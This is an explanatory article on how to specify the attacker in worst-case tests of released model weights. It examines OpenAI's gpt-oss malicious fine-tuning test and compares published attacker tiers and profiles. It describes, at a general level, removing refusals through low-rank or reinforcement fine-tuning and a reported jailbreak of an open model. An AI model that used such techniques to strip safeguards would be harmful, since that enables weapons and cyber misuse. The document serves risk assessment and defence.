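# Defining the attacker in worst-case tests of open-weight AI models

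## What a worst-case test of released weights is, and why it needs a stated attacker

When a developer publishes the trained parameters of an AI model, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Most people who change it want something harmless, such as a model that works better in their own language. A few may want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and they can retrain the model for that purpose. In a worst-case test, testers estimate how far those people would get by making the model as dangerous as they can before release and then measuring what it can do.

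The testers' money, time, data and skill represent those of an imagined attacker. An attacker definition is a written statement of these resources. Without one, a reader cannot tell what the test's result means.

### Weights and the ways people change them

A language model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful text. Current models have billions of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending for free. Most such releases leave out the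 training data and training code, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source", the more common term.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and it costs far less than the original training. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example requests with the desired answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An attacker needs a stock of good answers for supervised fine-tuning, whereas reinforcement learning requires a reliable way to score attempts and usually more computation and engineering skill.

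Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computing resources that either kind requires. For a layer whose weights form a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the trainer keeps *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* (*d* by *r*) and *A* (*r* by *k*), where *r* is small. The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the trainer adjusts 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would adjust. The resource savings are smaller than that ratio suggests because the whole model still has to fit in memory and run. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive modification, names LoRA as one of the methods that have made tampering more accessible.

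Developers fine-tune their models for safety, mainly to make them refuse harmful requests. Because refusal is a trained behaviour, more training can remove it.

People can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, a memory, and the chance to try again after a failure. Testers can also spend more computation on each question, for instance by sampling many answers and keeping the most common one. Elicitation means all such efforts to bring out a model's full ability, including training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It did no elicitation specific to the open models and warned that its scores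 probably understate their abilities slightly.

### Why testing the released version is not enough

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw a version that proves harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year. It had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote, and OpenAI cannot roll back the copies people have downloaded. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

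Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier for casual malicious users, but this does little against someone who already has a copy or knows where to find one. Developers cannot monitor requests or ban accounts when the model runs on private machines, and anyone running it can leave out the filters that screen a hosted model's inputs and outputs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

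This makes what the developer learns before release very important, and testing the model as released misleads the developer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of its own test of gpt-oss, regard this as the key flaw in earlier practice. On one set of biology questions, their released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but an attacker would remove those refusals first. After retraining, the model scored above the human experts.

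Many people already remove refusals from open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models modified in this way. This count is a crude measure and doesn't show how capable those models are, but it suggests that refusal removal is not a rare threat.

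Bengio and colleagues similarly write that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to strip safeguards, and they worry about the highly motivated minority. They conclude that developers should add tests for malicious fine-tuning to the assessments they would run on a closed model. One approach they describe is to judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They call this complex in practice and warn that small increases in risk can accumulate over many releases.

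The question has become more pressing as open models have improved. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed models by less than a year. AISI has since estimated that open models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

### Refusal removal and domain training

Wallace and colleagues divide malicious fine-tuning into two types. Refusal removal makes a model comply with harmful requests but teaches it nothing new about fields such as biology or hacking. Domain training improves the model's skill in such a field. An attacker may do both, but the two types require quite different resources, and readers can easily mistake a test of only one for a test of both.

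Removing a model's refusals usually takes little time or money. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps (weight updates) of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone even state-of-the-art safety training and "unlearning", which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model. The most durable safeguards that independent testers have examined lasted several hundred steps. Even if a safeguard lasted thousands of steps, an attacker might remove it in minutes for tens of dollars.

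That figure will not hold for every model. Tse and colleagues write that the largest open-weight models take substantial computation and expertise to run and fine-tune, so only well-resourced actors can tamper with them directly. But they add that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then only have to download. For refusal removal, the relevant attacker is therefore often the most skilled person willing to share their work.

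Domain training requires more of the attacker, who needs material for the model to learn from, a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and enough computation to train at length. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They add that dangerous skill can also arise without bad intent, as a by-product of fine-tuning for general science or defensive security work.

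How much each type matters depends on what the model's original training covered. If it covered a good deal of dangerous biology and only the model's refusals keep users from getting that information, removing the refusals exposes nearly all of the danger. If the developer kept that material out of the training data, removing refusals may expose very little, and the main uncertainty is how much an attacker could teach the model afterwards.

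### One model, two budgets

An invented example shows why the attacker has to be part of the result. A developer will not release a model if any modified version can solve more than 50 of 100 difficult laboratory problems. The unmodified model refuses nearly all of them and scores 3.

Suppose two teams test the same weights on the same problems, and the model fails if it scores above a set threshold. The first team spends $1,000. Over a weekend, it trains a low-rank adapter that removes the model's refusals, and it connects the model to a web browser. The model scores 34 and passes. The second team spends $1 million, paying specialists to write and mark practice problems and running reinforcement learning for several weeks. This time the model scores 61 and fails. Each team could truthfully report that it had tried to make the model as dangerous as it could.

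Let *C*(*b*) be the highest score that any modification costing no more than *b* can produce. A worst case is a maximum over a set of options, and the budget *b* defines that set. *C*(*b*) never falls as *b* grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make every modification available to one with a smaller budget. A claim that a model is "safe in the worst case" is therefore incomplete unless it states *b*.

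Every release would fail a test that set no limit on the attacker, so such a test could not help anyone choose between releases. Casper and colleagues note that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and an attacker with unlimited means could train a dangerous model of their own without using the released one.

The $1,000 team in the example showed only that *C*($1,000) is at least 34. A cleverer team with the same money might have reached 45 or 55. A worst-case test can therefore mislead by simulating a weaker attacker than the one people worry about, or by simulating the right attacker badly.

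Choices such as the learning rate, the number of steps, the training algorithm and the contents of the dataset can change the outcome of an attack, according to Casper and colleagues. They also describe safeguards that withstood some forms of tampering and failed against others. *TamperBench*, which covers 21 models and nine attacks, was created partly because studies of tamper resistance differ so much in their attacks, assumed attackers and metrics that their results are hard to compare. There are also few results to compare for frontier open-weight models. Casper and colleagues knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

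Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, finds that pre-release work on misuse routinely leaves its assumptions about the attacker implicit or inconsistent. He wants developers to write these assumptions down before testing starts, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial. Otherwise, a developer could look at the scores first and then choose an attacker weak enough for the model to pass.

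### The thief and the prompter

Two other attackers often turn up in the same discussions, and their resources do not belong in this definition.

One kind of attacker is a thief who steals weights that a developer meant to keep private. Bengio and colleagues describe possible thieves ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, and knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The thief's main obstacle is the developer's security, so a definition of the thief has to cover network intrusion, bribed employees and physical access to data centres. That obstacle does not exist for an open-weight model. After a successful theft, the thief can modify the weights just as anyone can modify those of an open-weight model.

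The other attacker jailbreaks a hosted model by writing prompts that get around its safeguards. This attacker never touches the weights, and the developer may notice the attempt, close the account or patch the weakness. Jailbreaks also work on downloaded models. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, spent a week on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and got it to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons by interfering with the standing instructions that govern its replies. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore use prompting too, but as Tse and colleagues point out, a test that uses only prompting gives a lower bound on what the weights can do.

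Several companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a paid service, and researchers have broken safeguards that way. But the company can still inspect the training data and withdraw the service, which no one can do once the weights are public.

### What an attacker definition has to specify

A usable definition for a worst-case test covers at least four attributes:

- Compute and time: how many hours on what kind of chip, and over how many weeks. This limits the length of training, the size of model the attacker can handle, and the number of failed runs they can afford.
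- Data and subject knowledge: what training material the attacker can obtain or write, and whether they can tell a correct answer from one that merely sounds right.
- Machine-learning skill: whether the attacker follows a published recipe or can build and repair a reinforcement-learning system. Skill determines how much they get out of the same chips.
- Other tools: the search engines, specialist software and other AI models that the attacker may combine with this one. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant textbook or paper.

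A single sum of money, as in the invented example, cannot replace these four. An attacker with money can buy chips within hours but may need months to find a virologist willing to help, and may never find one. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would hinder an attacker. Two definitions with the same budget could therefore lead to very different results if one gives the attacker the data for free and the other makes the attacker collect it.

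Zhang lists six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Most of these map easily onto the four above. Organisational capacity and operational infrastructure fit less well, because they seem to affect a group's ability to carry out an attack at least as much as its ability to retrain a model.

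## A published attacker definition, line by line: OpenAI's gpt-oss test

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August 2025, under a licence that lets anyone modify the weights and publish the result. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They wrote a definition of the attacker they were simulating, which few developers have done.

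The attacker in OpenAI's test has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in the relevant field, and a seven-figure dollar budget for time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical summary that accompanied the release, contains a looser version of the same definition. It omits the limit on training from scratch and gives the attacker "a large budget of compute" without a figure, so someone who read only the model card could not tell whether OpenAI meant an attacker with $100,000 or $100 million.

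### What each clause settles

The requirement of technical expertise excludes a novice who can download a model but cannot train one. The model card adds that the attacker knows machine learning. Neither description specifies whether the attacker knows any biology or has ever broken into a computer system. A machine-learning engineer who has never worked in a laboratory and a virologist who has taught herself to fine-tune both fit the word "technical", but their domain training would probably produce quite different models.

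The infrastructure clause is more demanding than it looks, because reinforcement learning on a model with 117 billion weights needs software that can keep many chips working together through many thousands of attempts. OpenAI used the internal system that trains its own o-series reasoning models, and few attackers would have anything as good. This strengthens a reassuring result, since an attacker using the same methods with worse tools would be unlikely to get further. An alarming result would have been harder to interpret, because nobody could have said how many people outside the leading developers were able to repeat it.

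The data clause lets the attacker collect training data and sets no limit on its amount or cost. "Collect" could mean downloading public datasets or paying specialists to write new ones. The testers describe their own data as fairly small and patchy in coverage, so the attacker they defined may have more or better data than the one they simulated.

Only the budget clause contains a number, and "seven figures" could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. The budget covers only chip time, not wages, laboratory supplies or specialists' fees. It also describes what the attacker could spend, and the testers may have spent much less, so a reader needs both figures to judge the test. In the model card's appendix, OpenAI lists cost estimates as a matter for follow-up.

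The last clause excludes anyone who could build an equivalent model without OpenAI's help. That makes sense if the question is what the release adds, since such an attacker would gain little from it. But the clause is somewhat at odds with the seven-figure budget. According to OpenAI, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, so an attacker in the middle of the budget range could rent the chips to repeat the training run.

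Something other than the price of chips must stop them, but the clause does not specify what. It could be the lack of a prepared dataset of trillions of tokens (word fragments), the cost of the failed experiments that come before a successful run, or a lack of expertise. If it is expertise, an attacker who hires a few engineers from a leading developer no longer fits the definition, even without spending more on chips.

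### Time, people, laboratories and intent

None of the five clauses sets a time limit for the attacker. A budget for GPU hours is a poor substitute, because an attacker can spend $3 million on training in a month or spread it over two years, learning from each failure. The attacker can also wait for better training methods, since nobody can recall the weights. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, were working towards a release. When the company asked outsiders to comment on its method, it would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

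The definition also leaves out how many people are involved. One person rarely has skills in reinforcement-learning engineering, virology and practical hacking, so an attacker with all the listed abilities is more likely to be a team. A team has to recruit and pay its members and keep its work secret, and a budget for chips doesn't account for any of this.

The definition also leaves out laboratory access. This omission matters less for the test itself, because the biology part measured answers to questions, which don't require a laboratory. It matters more when a reader uses the scores to estimate harm. A model that corrects errors in a written procedure is very useful to a group with equipment and laboratory skills, but possibly of little use to a group with neither.

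The definition reflects the attacker's intent only in its choice of fields. OpenAI retrained the model for biology and hacking because it thought the model might reach a dangerous level in those fields. The definition does not distinguish a hacker who must avoid detection from one who doesn't need to, which affects how to read one of the results.

### How the testers modified the model

Wallace and colleagues took a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b and continued its reinforcement learning, an approach they call incremental. The model ran at its highest reasoning setting during training and evaluation. One stage of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals. The rest of the training aimed to make it more skilled.

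For biology, the testers trained the model to search the web while working on tasks related to creating biological threats. Some of these tasks drew on data from human experts. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. The model worked at a command line with standard security tools installed. It could also browse the web, but the testers blocked every site they found that published solutions.

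OpenAI also tried a few cheaper ways of raising the hacking score. It trained the model on successful solutions from an early version of o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, and had the model propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. Nothing it tried added more than four percentage points.

OpenAI did not try everything its attacker could do. Its scaffolds were basic, and it names several things that might have helped: a scaffold that splits work among several copies of the model, specialist software, and combining gpt-oss with other models. Further pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, might also have helped, particularly on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. An attacker with several million dollars could attempt all of these. The model card is inconsistent, describing the biology conditions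 as designed to test the model's "upper-bound capabilities" but saying that the hacking results "likely represent lower bounds". The results in both fields are likely lower bounds.

### Results against human experts and o3

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a level called High for dangerous abilities in each field. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either biology or hacking. The main comparisons in the model card were these:

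| Test | Human baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | Every model scored above it |
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions that people outside the field would struggle to answer | 63% (80th-percentile expert) and 80% (experts' most common answer) | Every model beat 63%, none beat 80% |
| ProtocolQA: 108 questions on errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median expert) and 54% (OpenAI's higher baseline) | Every model scored below both |
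| TroubleshootingBench: errors in 52 unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Every model scored below it |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | None given | The retrained model came 3 points below o3 |
| Cyber range: five simulated attacks on a network | None given | Every model scored 0% without help |

OpenAI o3 came first on all four biology tests in the table. The company had already judged o3 to be below High, and the argument is that the retrained gpt-oss must be below High too because it is generally weaker than o3. This argument depends on the judgement about o3. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it has internal thresholds but did not share them.

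In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browsing tool and the removal of refusals. A poorer attacker could copy these most easily, but would struggle to reproduce the training that taught the model to browse well. The rest of the domain training seems to have added little, perhaps because there was little left to gain or because the training data were too thin to teach the model much. The test cannot show which explanation is right. If the data were too thin, an attacker with better data might improve the model further.

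Retraining barely improved the model's hacking, and the rise on professional challenges was within the margin of error. The unmodified model had never refused the hacking tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The retrained model did not try to browse in 74% of its runs, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from poor general habits, such as misjudging how long a command would take or dropping a promising approach too early.

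An attacker can also simply keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts *k*, using the formula

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt, and *α* adjusts for how repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If *α* were 0.5, 367 attempts would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Fitted to the test data, the formula predicts that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

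According to OpenAI's gpt-oss paper, many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced group searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines. Someone attacking a live system would risk detection with each try. The definition covers both attackers, even though the same score implies a different level of danger from each.

### Two attackers in one comparison

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would be more dangerous than the most capable open-weight models already available. It compared the retrained gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them matched the retrained gpt-oss or came close.

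The testers maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but used only jailbreak prompts to get past the rival models' refusals. The rivals also had no web browser for the long-form biology questions. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to retrain every model in the comparison. The test therefore compares an attacker who uses gpt-oss with a seven-figure budget and OpenAI's training system to one who uses DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi with only jailbreak prompts.

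OpenAI points out that the imbalance mostly favours gpt-oss, so a rival that still matches it is probably at least as capable. This holds if competent fine-tuning would not lower the rival's score. Suppose the retrained gpt-oss scores 50 and a prompted rival scores 48. Retraining might raise the rival to 49, leaving gpt-oss one point ahead, or to 65, leaving gpt-oss 15 points behind. Leaving aside random error, gpt-oss could therefore add at most the measured two points over the rival on that test.

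The comparison is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the rivals are. A reader who concludes that the open models already available were about as capable as the retrained gpt-oss could be underestimating them, because an attacker who retrained one might have made it considerably more capable. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn against relying on marginal risk alone.

Models with similar scores may also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune and run, which the paper mentions as factors its scores do not capture. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. An attacker with one such chip might get more out of it than out of a rival that scores the same but needs a rack of them, so what a release adds also depends on the attacker.

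The date of the comparison also matters. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that OpenAI hired as an outside assessor, found that the retrained gpt-oss generally beat an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model it had for comparison. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and OpenAI's own follow-up found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Within weeks, these releases had greatly strengthened the case that gpt-oss added little.

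Wallace and colleagues have since reworded their conclusion. In their August 2025 abstract, they wrote that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote that the results led them to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited". This changes the conclusion from a description of how OpenAI used the test to a prediction about real-world harm. The prediction holds only if real attackers are no more capable than the simulated one.

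### METR's request and the biology start-up

METR reviewed the method before the release, under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of anything METR published about it. One of METR's most urgent recommendations was that OpenAI clarify its assumptions about the compute, machine-learning expertise and data access of "low-resource actors". METR considers this recommendation met, citing the definition in the paper by Wallace and colleagues.

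That answer gives "low-resource" an unusual meaning. The attacker in the paper has millions of dollars for chips and strong reinforcement-learning infrastructure, which is modest only compared with the resources of a large AI developer or a state. A hobbyist working for a weekend on a rented GPU has far fewer resources. The test probably covers the hobbyist too, but the definition provides no estimate of what the hobbyist could achieve.

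OpenAI did not ask METR whether gpt-oss would pose a risk if someone with more resources than the defined attacker increased its dangerous abilities, by accident or on purpose. METR's example of this case, which was outside the threat model, is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

As the example shows, the budget clause rests on the assumption that the attacker pays for all the retraining. Suppose the start-up, meaning no harm, spends $30 million teaching gpt-oss to plan laboratory work for drug discovery and publishes the result. An attacker with $1,000 can then download the new weights, remove whatever refusals remain, and have a model that even the attacker in OpenAI's test, with a seven-figure budget, probably could not have afforded to make.

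This case seems worth including because developers publish weights largely so that other people will invest in improving them, and OpenAI's licence lets those people publish the results. A well-funded company with a legitimate interest in biology also seems more likely to appear than a malicious group with the same money. There are still reasons to leave the case out. OpenAI cannot simulate every company that might build on its model, and a start-up with $30 million could have chosen Qwen or DeepSeek instead. If developers were held responsible for every later investment in their weights, they might never release anything.

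A definition can deal with this by stating the attacker's starting point separately from the budget. The attacker may start with the weights as the developer released them, or with the most capable modified version that someone else is likely to publish within a stated period, such as two years after release. OpenAI's test covers the first starting point. Testing the second would require a forecast of what legitimate users will build, as well as an estimate of the attacker's budget.

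## Choosing the type of attacker: published tiers and profiles

OpenAI wrote its attacker definition for a single test. Testers can also adapt published scales, which come in two forms. A ladder ranks attackers from weakest to strongest and describes each rung in a few sentences. A profile system rates each attribute separately, such as money or technical skill, so an attacker can be high on one and low on another.

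The scales below had different purposes, and each needs changes before it can define the attacker in a worst-case test.

### Five levels for thieves

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* to advise developers on protecting weights they want to keep private. It needed a way to match security measures to the thieves those measures should stop. After consulting experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, it defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report from the same organisation, reprinted the definitions:

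| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Many hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced information-security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations; also insiders |
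| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

Each budget covers one operation. From OC2 upwards, attackers also bring equipment and software they already have. At OC4 and OC5, a state helps them, and can give them legal cover and intercept communications.

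Each level includes the abilities of all the levels below it. Each also has a title, such as "amateur attempts" for OC1, but RAND says the full definition overrides the title. This rule is sensible for any attacker definition, because two readers may imagine very different people when they see "amateur" but have much less room to disagree about "one person, several days, $1,000".

### Why these levels fit released weights badly

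RAND excluded published models from its report because there is no value in securing copies of something anyone can download. Its levels describe the work of obtaining the weights, and a worst-case test starts once the attacker has them. RAND assumes that a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computation to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The levels include no money, time or skill for retraining the model.

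The definitions also describe the wrong skills for testing open-weight models. They cover information security and, at the higher levels, intelligence gathering and physical operations such as break-ins. Nothing in the definition of OC2 suggests that the attacker can fine-tune a model, and none of the levels mentions biology. Someone could be an expert at breaking into computer networks and not know how to write a reward function for reinforcement learning.

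OC3 is the clearest example of the problem. It combines ten-person hacking groups with insiders, who have far fewer resources but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment. An insider's access gives no advantage when the model's weights are open, but their knowledge might. One of the definition's examples is a senior member of a developer's research team, who could probably retrain a released model better than ten professional hackers could.

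The tiers' budgets are also hard to apply to tests of open-weight models. An OC4 operation has 100 people and $10 million for a year, or $100,000 per person. If that sum includes wages, little remains for chips. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss test has a seven-figure budget for chip time alone. That budget would place the attacker at OC4, alongside national intelligence agencies, although OpenAI's definition doesn't require a large staff or help from a state.

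RAND also warns that cost estimates can understate what states can do. A state that has already paid to develop a hacking tool can reuse it for much less than it would cost someone else to build it. The same should apply to training. A group that already owns a GPU cluster could retrain a model for little more than the price of electricity. A definition of the attacker therefore needs to list what they own as well as what they can spend.

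Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused the five levels for the theft of training techniques and design know-how, with little alteration because this is still theft. But they note that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, although a thief without them might sell it to someone better equipped. The benefit of retraining a released model also depends on what the recipient can already do, and the levels have no way to record this.

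Testers can still define an attacker in the same terms as the levels, by giving a headcount, a duration, a sum of money and a list of existing assets. This is much clearer than calling the attacker "well-resourced".

### Four types of actor for open weights

Tse and colleagues designed their ladder for open-weight models and rank actors mainly by what they can do to the weights. They describe "at least four" types:

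- Ordinary users do not modify the weights. They rely on standard software for running models, published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools for getting past safeguards.
- Skilled developers have a single node, meaning one machine that usually holds several GPUs, and use publicly available tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning, for building agents around a model, and for optimising the whole system.
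- Well-resourced actors have technical expertise, their own data, and money and computation comparable to those of a developer team.

These divisions suit a worst-case test much better. A skilled developer could remove a model's refusals with a published recipe. Domain training on the scale of OpenAI's would probably require a professional team or a well-resourced actor.

However, the descriptions contain no sums of money, headcounts or durations. Tse and colleagues use the types to help judge how much risk a release creates, and they don't set a test budget for each one. A tester has to supply the numbers, which will differ between models because the same person might be able to retrain one release but not another. For example, gpt-oss-120b fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte per weight, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so a skilled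 developer with eight of those GPUs, which hold 640 gigabytes in total, couldn't load it without compressing it further.

The top tier is awkward for a different reason, because an attacker with resources comparable to a developer's might be able to train an equivalent model from scratch. OpenAI excluded such attackers from its definition, while Tse and colleagues want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from an open-weight model through fine-tuning. If "developer team" means the people who fine-tune a finished model, the tier is a demanding but reasonable standard. If it means everyone and everything needed to build the model, the strongest attacker has the least use for the release. A tester who adopts this tier should say which meaning they intend.

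Tse and colleagues also point out that an open release reaches all four types, because the developer cannot choose who gets the model. They conclude that an open-weight model may need a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities than a hosted one. They add that the limit could rise over time if the wider community becomes good at finding and dealing with threats.

The fact that most people who download a model will probably be ordinary users is a poor reason for a tester to simulate one. Tse and colleagues think the interaction between attacker types matters more than any type alone, because ordinary users can run a version of the model that a professional team has already stripped of its safeguards.

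### Six attributes instead of one rank

Zhang replaces the single rank with a grid of six attributes. He developed it for a master's degree at Tsinghua University, and it is a proposal rather than an established standard. Each attribute has four or five tiers, and a complete profile takes one tier from each row:

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls their own copy | Builds workflows and tools around models | Changes the weights directly | Achieves what the field thought impossible |
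| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Has some specific expertise, can plan an approach | Carries out and troubleshoots work alone | Has intuitive mastery, innovates |
| Organisational capacity (C) | One person, or a cluster of up to four | About 4 to 12 people, informal leadership | 12 to 30, defined roles | 30 to 100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institution |
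| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Purpose-built and under their own control | Large, sustained facilities | No fifth tier |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under 24 hours | 1 day to 1 week | 1 week to 1 month | 1 to 6 months | Over 6 months |

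The skill tiers are based on a scale from STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats. For the organisational tiers, Zhang draws on Kilberg's study of 254 cases from a terrorism database. The study sorted groups by whether they had leaders, specialised roles and a central command. The knowledge tiers come partly from research on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people can't get from written instructions alone.

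A grid like this makes omissions easy to see. The attacker in OpenAI's test can run reinforcement learning on the weights, which corresponds to S4. A seven-figure budget for chips means at least F4. Strong training infrastructure suggests I2 or I3, depending on whether the attacker owns it. OpenAI's definition gives no basis for choosing tiers for domain knowledge, organisation or time, which make up the other half of the profile.

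The grid is less helpful for rating the ability to change a model's weights, the skill that matters most to a worst-case test. S4 covers every method, including refusal removal, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and pre-training. A hobbyist who runs someone else's refusal-removal script and an engineer who builds a training system for a 117-billion-weight model both count as S4. The ladder from Tse and colleagues separates these two people, and a tester using the grid could split S4 the same way. Zhang mentions a 2024 scale from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that similarly rates the ability to customise a model separately from the ability to train a foundation model.

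The infrastructure row has the opposite problem, because it combines resources that a tester would want to keep separate. Access to a university's laboratory and access to its computers are both I2. A biologist with a laboratory to try out a large model's advice, but no GPUs to retrain the model, therefore gets the same code as a computer scientist with GPUs but no laboratory.

### Where the money and time boundaries come from

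Zhang set the money tiers by looking for clusters in what past attackers had spent, adjusted to 2026 dollars. His main source is Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. He uses individual cases for the rest of the scale. The 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms cost at most about $75, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent around $69 million on its sarin programme. Some of the single-incident figures are his own estimates, and he calls the top tier preliminary because it has so few cases.

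These records show what attackers spent, but the attribute is supposed to measure what they could spend. A cell that built a bomb for $5,000 may have had $100,000 available. Nearly all the cases also involve conventional violence, which has different costs from machine learning. At $2 an hour, an attacker with just under $1,000 could rent an H100 for almost 500 hours, which may be enough to remove a model's refusals many times over. The $1,000 boundary is therefore little help in identifying who can modify a model, though it may distinguish a knife attack from a bomb plot.

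Zhang also checked the tiers against current prices. He places buying a GPU cluster for fine-tuning in F3 and large-scale malicious fine-tuning in F4. His source for the F4 placement is OpenAI's gpt-oss paper, so the placement isn't independent evidence that OpenAI chose a realistic budget.

The time tiers draw on two datasets. The first, the American Terrorism Study, covers 1,360 cases from 1980 to 2016, 272 of which had usable timing information. About 5% of those plots involved less than a day of planning, a fifth took no more than ten days, and 98% ended within three years.

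Zhang says the middle half of these cases ran from 20 to about 95 days, but that doesn't match the quartiles he lists, which are 0 to 20 days, 21 to 95, 96 to 285, and 286 or more. If the quartiles are right, half of the plots took longer than 95 days, and the middle half ran from about 20 to 285 days. More than a quarter would then have lasted over six months, which would make a T5 attacker fairly common among terrorists whose planning time is known.

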